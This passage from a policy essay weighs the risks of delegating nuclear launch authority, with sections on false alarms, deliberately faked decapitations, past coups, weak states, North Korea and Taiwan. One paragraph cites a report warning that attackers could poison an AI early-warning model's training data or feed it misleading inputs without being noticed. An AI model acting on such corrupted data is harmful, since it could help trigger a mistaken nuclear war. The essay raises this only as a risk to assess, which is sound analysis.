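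The officials may also fail to judge independently during a false alarm. If all nine see the same convincing but false radar picture, three approvals may be worth little more than one. Members of one party or faction may think alike or follow whichever general speaks first. The rule would work better if the officials were in different places, used different communications and received evidence from different sources.

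Three people also need time to find one another and talk, so the rule suits a reply that can wait for hours better than one needed in five minutes. It would be dangerous to let any three officials start a war while the leader is well and reachable. Their authority should begin only when the leader is dead or unreachable, so the rule also needs a way to establish that.

### A faked decapitation

The calculations so far are based on accidental false triggers, but someone could also cause one deliberately. A third country might want to draw two rivals into a war. Schwartz and Horowitz warn that states or other groups could hack an automated launch system for this purpose. If the order takes effect when contact with the capital is lost and there are signs of an attack, the attacker could trigger it without killing anyone, by jamming communications, setting off an explosion and circulating a forged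 announcement of the leader's death.

AI could make the forgery more convincing and give attackers a way into the warning system. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* warns that an attacker could distort early warning by planting bad data while a model is being trained or by feeding it misleading inputs later. It adds that such tampering could spread unnoticed because large models are hard to inspect.

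Deliberate triggers can easily cause more mistaken wars than accidental ones. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that somebody tries to fake a decapitation, and half of the attempts start a war. That would add 50 mistaken wars to the original ten over 100,000 years. To justify delegation, the benefit of each reply that only delegation makes possible would then have to be 6.7 times the harm of a mistaken war, instead of 1.1 times. Barrett and colleagues estimated that terrorists with a nuclear weapon were much less likely than ordinary false alarms to create the appearance of a missile attack. But a rate based on past behaviour may be a poor guide once a government has given attackers a new mechanism to exploit.

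A domestic faction might want to trigger emergency powers for its own ends. On 20 July 1944, German officers tried to kill Adolf Hitler with a bomb and then tried to seize power using Valkyrie, an official emergency plan for the reserve army to put down unrest inside Germany. The plotters sent orders saying Hitler was dead, but he had survived. The major whose troops were sealing off the government quarter in Berlin changed sides after Hitler spoke to him by telephone.

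In August 1991, Soviet hardliners cut President Mikhail Gorbachev's telephone lines at his holiday home in Crimea and announced that he was too ill to govern, and the vice-president claimed his powers. The coup collapsed within three days and nobody used it to start a war, but during that time the officers of a nuclear superpower could not easily check whether their president was really ill.

Orders that take effect when contact with a leader is lost are especially easy to abuse, because cutting a communication line is easier than faking a nuclear explosion on several kinds of sensor. A government can require positive evidence of an attack and a waiting period, give officers several ways to reach a living leader, and let a genuine leader cancel the authority at any time. These precautions make a decapitation strike harder to fake, but a real attacker could interfere with each of them.

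Publicity creates a similar problem. The arrangement can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, but, as Feaver and Geers point out, revealing too much helps the enemy defeat it. A government could announce that a reply will follow but keep the exact conditions secret, though outsiders would then find it harder to tell a reckless system from a careful one.

### The case of a weak state

Delegation makes most sense for a small country that has a few launchers, a single good command centre and a powerful enemy nearby. It may have no submarines and nowhere remote to send its leaders. Suppose the yearly chance of a disabling attack is 1 in 100, and the country could reply to 30 per cent of such attacks without delegation but 80 per cent with it. Suppose also that its cruder warning system makes false triggers ten times as common as in the first example, so the yearly chance that one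 starts a war is 1 in 1,000.

Over 100,000 years, delegation rescues 500 replies and starts 100 mistaken wars. It is worth the risk if the benefit of a rescued reply is more than a fifth of the harm of a mistaken war. If delegation also prevents a tenth of the attacks, it prevents 100 attacks, as many as the mistaken wars it starts. The safer alternatives may be too expensive or take years to build, and a country that expects to lose its launchers in an afternoon can't wait for a slow succession. Delegation could be rational for such a government.

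A mistaken war could also destroy a weak state, so the harm to weigh against the time saved may be very large. Its leaders may ignore the harm to other countries. If a false trigger launches a nuclear missile at a neighbour, people who had no say in the arrangement will die. Premise 5 can therefore be true for the government that delegates even if it is false for the world as a whole.

North Korea, with its law on automatic nuclear strikes, is the clearest example of a state in this position. Kim has not otherwise loosened his control. Cole (2026) reports in *North Korea drops new constitution* that the constitution, amended in March 2026 and published in November, strengthens his authority over the nuclear forces. A leader who fears a coup as well as an invasion may want his officers to have the power to fire only after his death.

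Some governments may try to manage this by keeping tight control in peacetime and loosening it in a crisis. The Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* warns that such changes could affect the risk of deliberate, mistaken and unauthorised nuclear use. Loosening control only in a crisis leaves fewer days on which a false trigger could start a war, but those are the most dangerous days. In Barrett and colleagues' model, crises between the United States and Russia last two to four weeks and probably occur about once in fifty years, yet they account for roughly half of the average risk.

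Taiwan has chosen a more limited form of delegation. Its defence ministry told lawmakers in December 2025 that all units could respond to a sudden Chinese attack without waiting for orders, the Taipei Times (2025) reported. The Washington Times (2025) noted that this could keep the island's defenders fighting if China jammed their communications or killed the political leadership. A unit under fire can usually see that the attack is real, and if it fires only at the attacking forces, it is resisting a war that China has already chosen to start.

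Even this authority needs limits, because Chinese forces operate around Taiwan almost every day, which gives Taiwanese officers many chances to mistake a drill for an invasion. Authorizing them to shoot at landing craft approaching a beach would carry much less risk than authorizing them to fire missiles at ports in China, though the missiles might do more to stop a real invasion.
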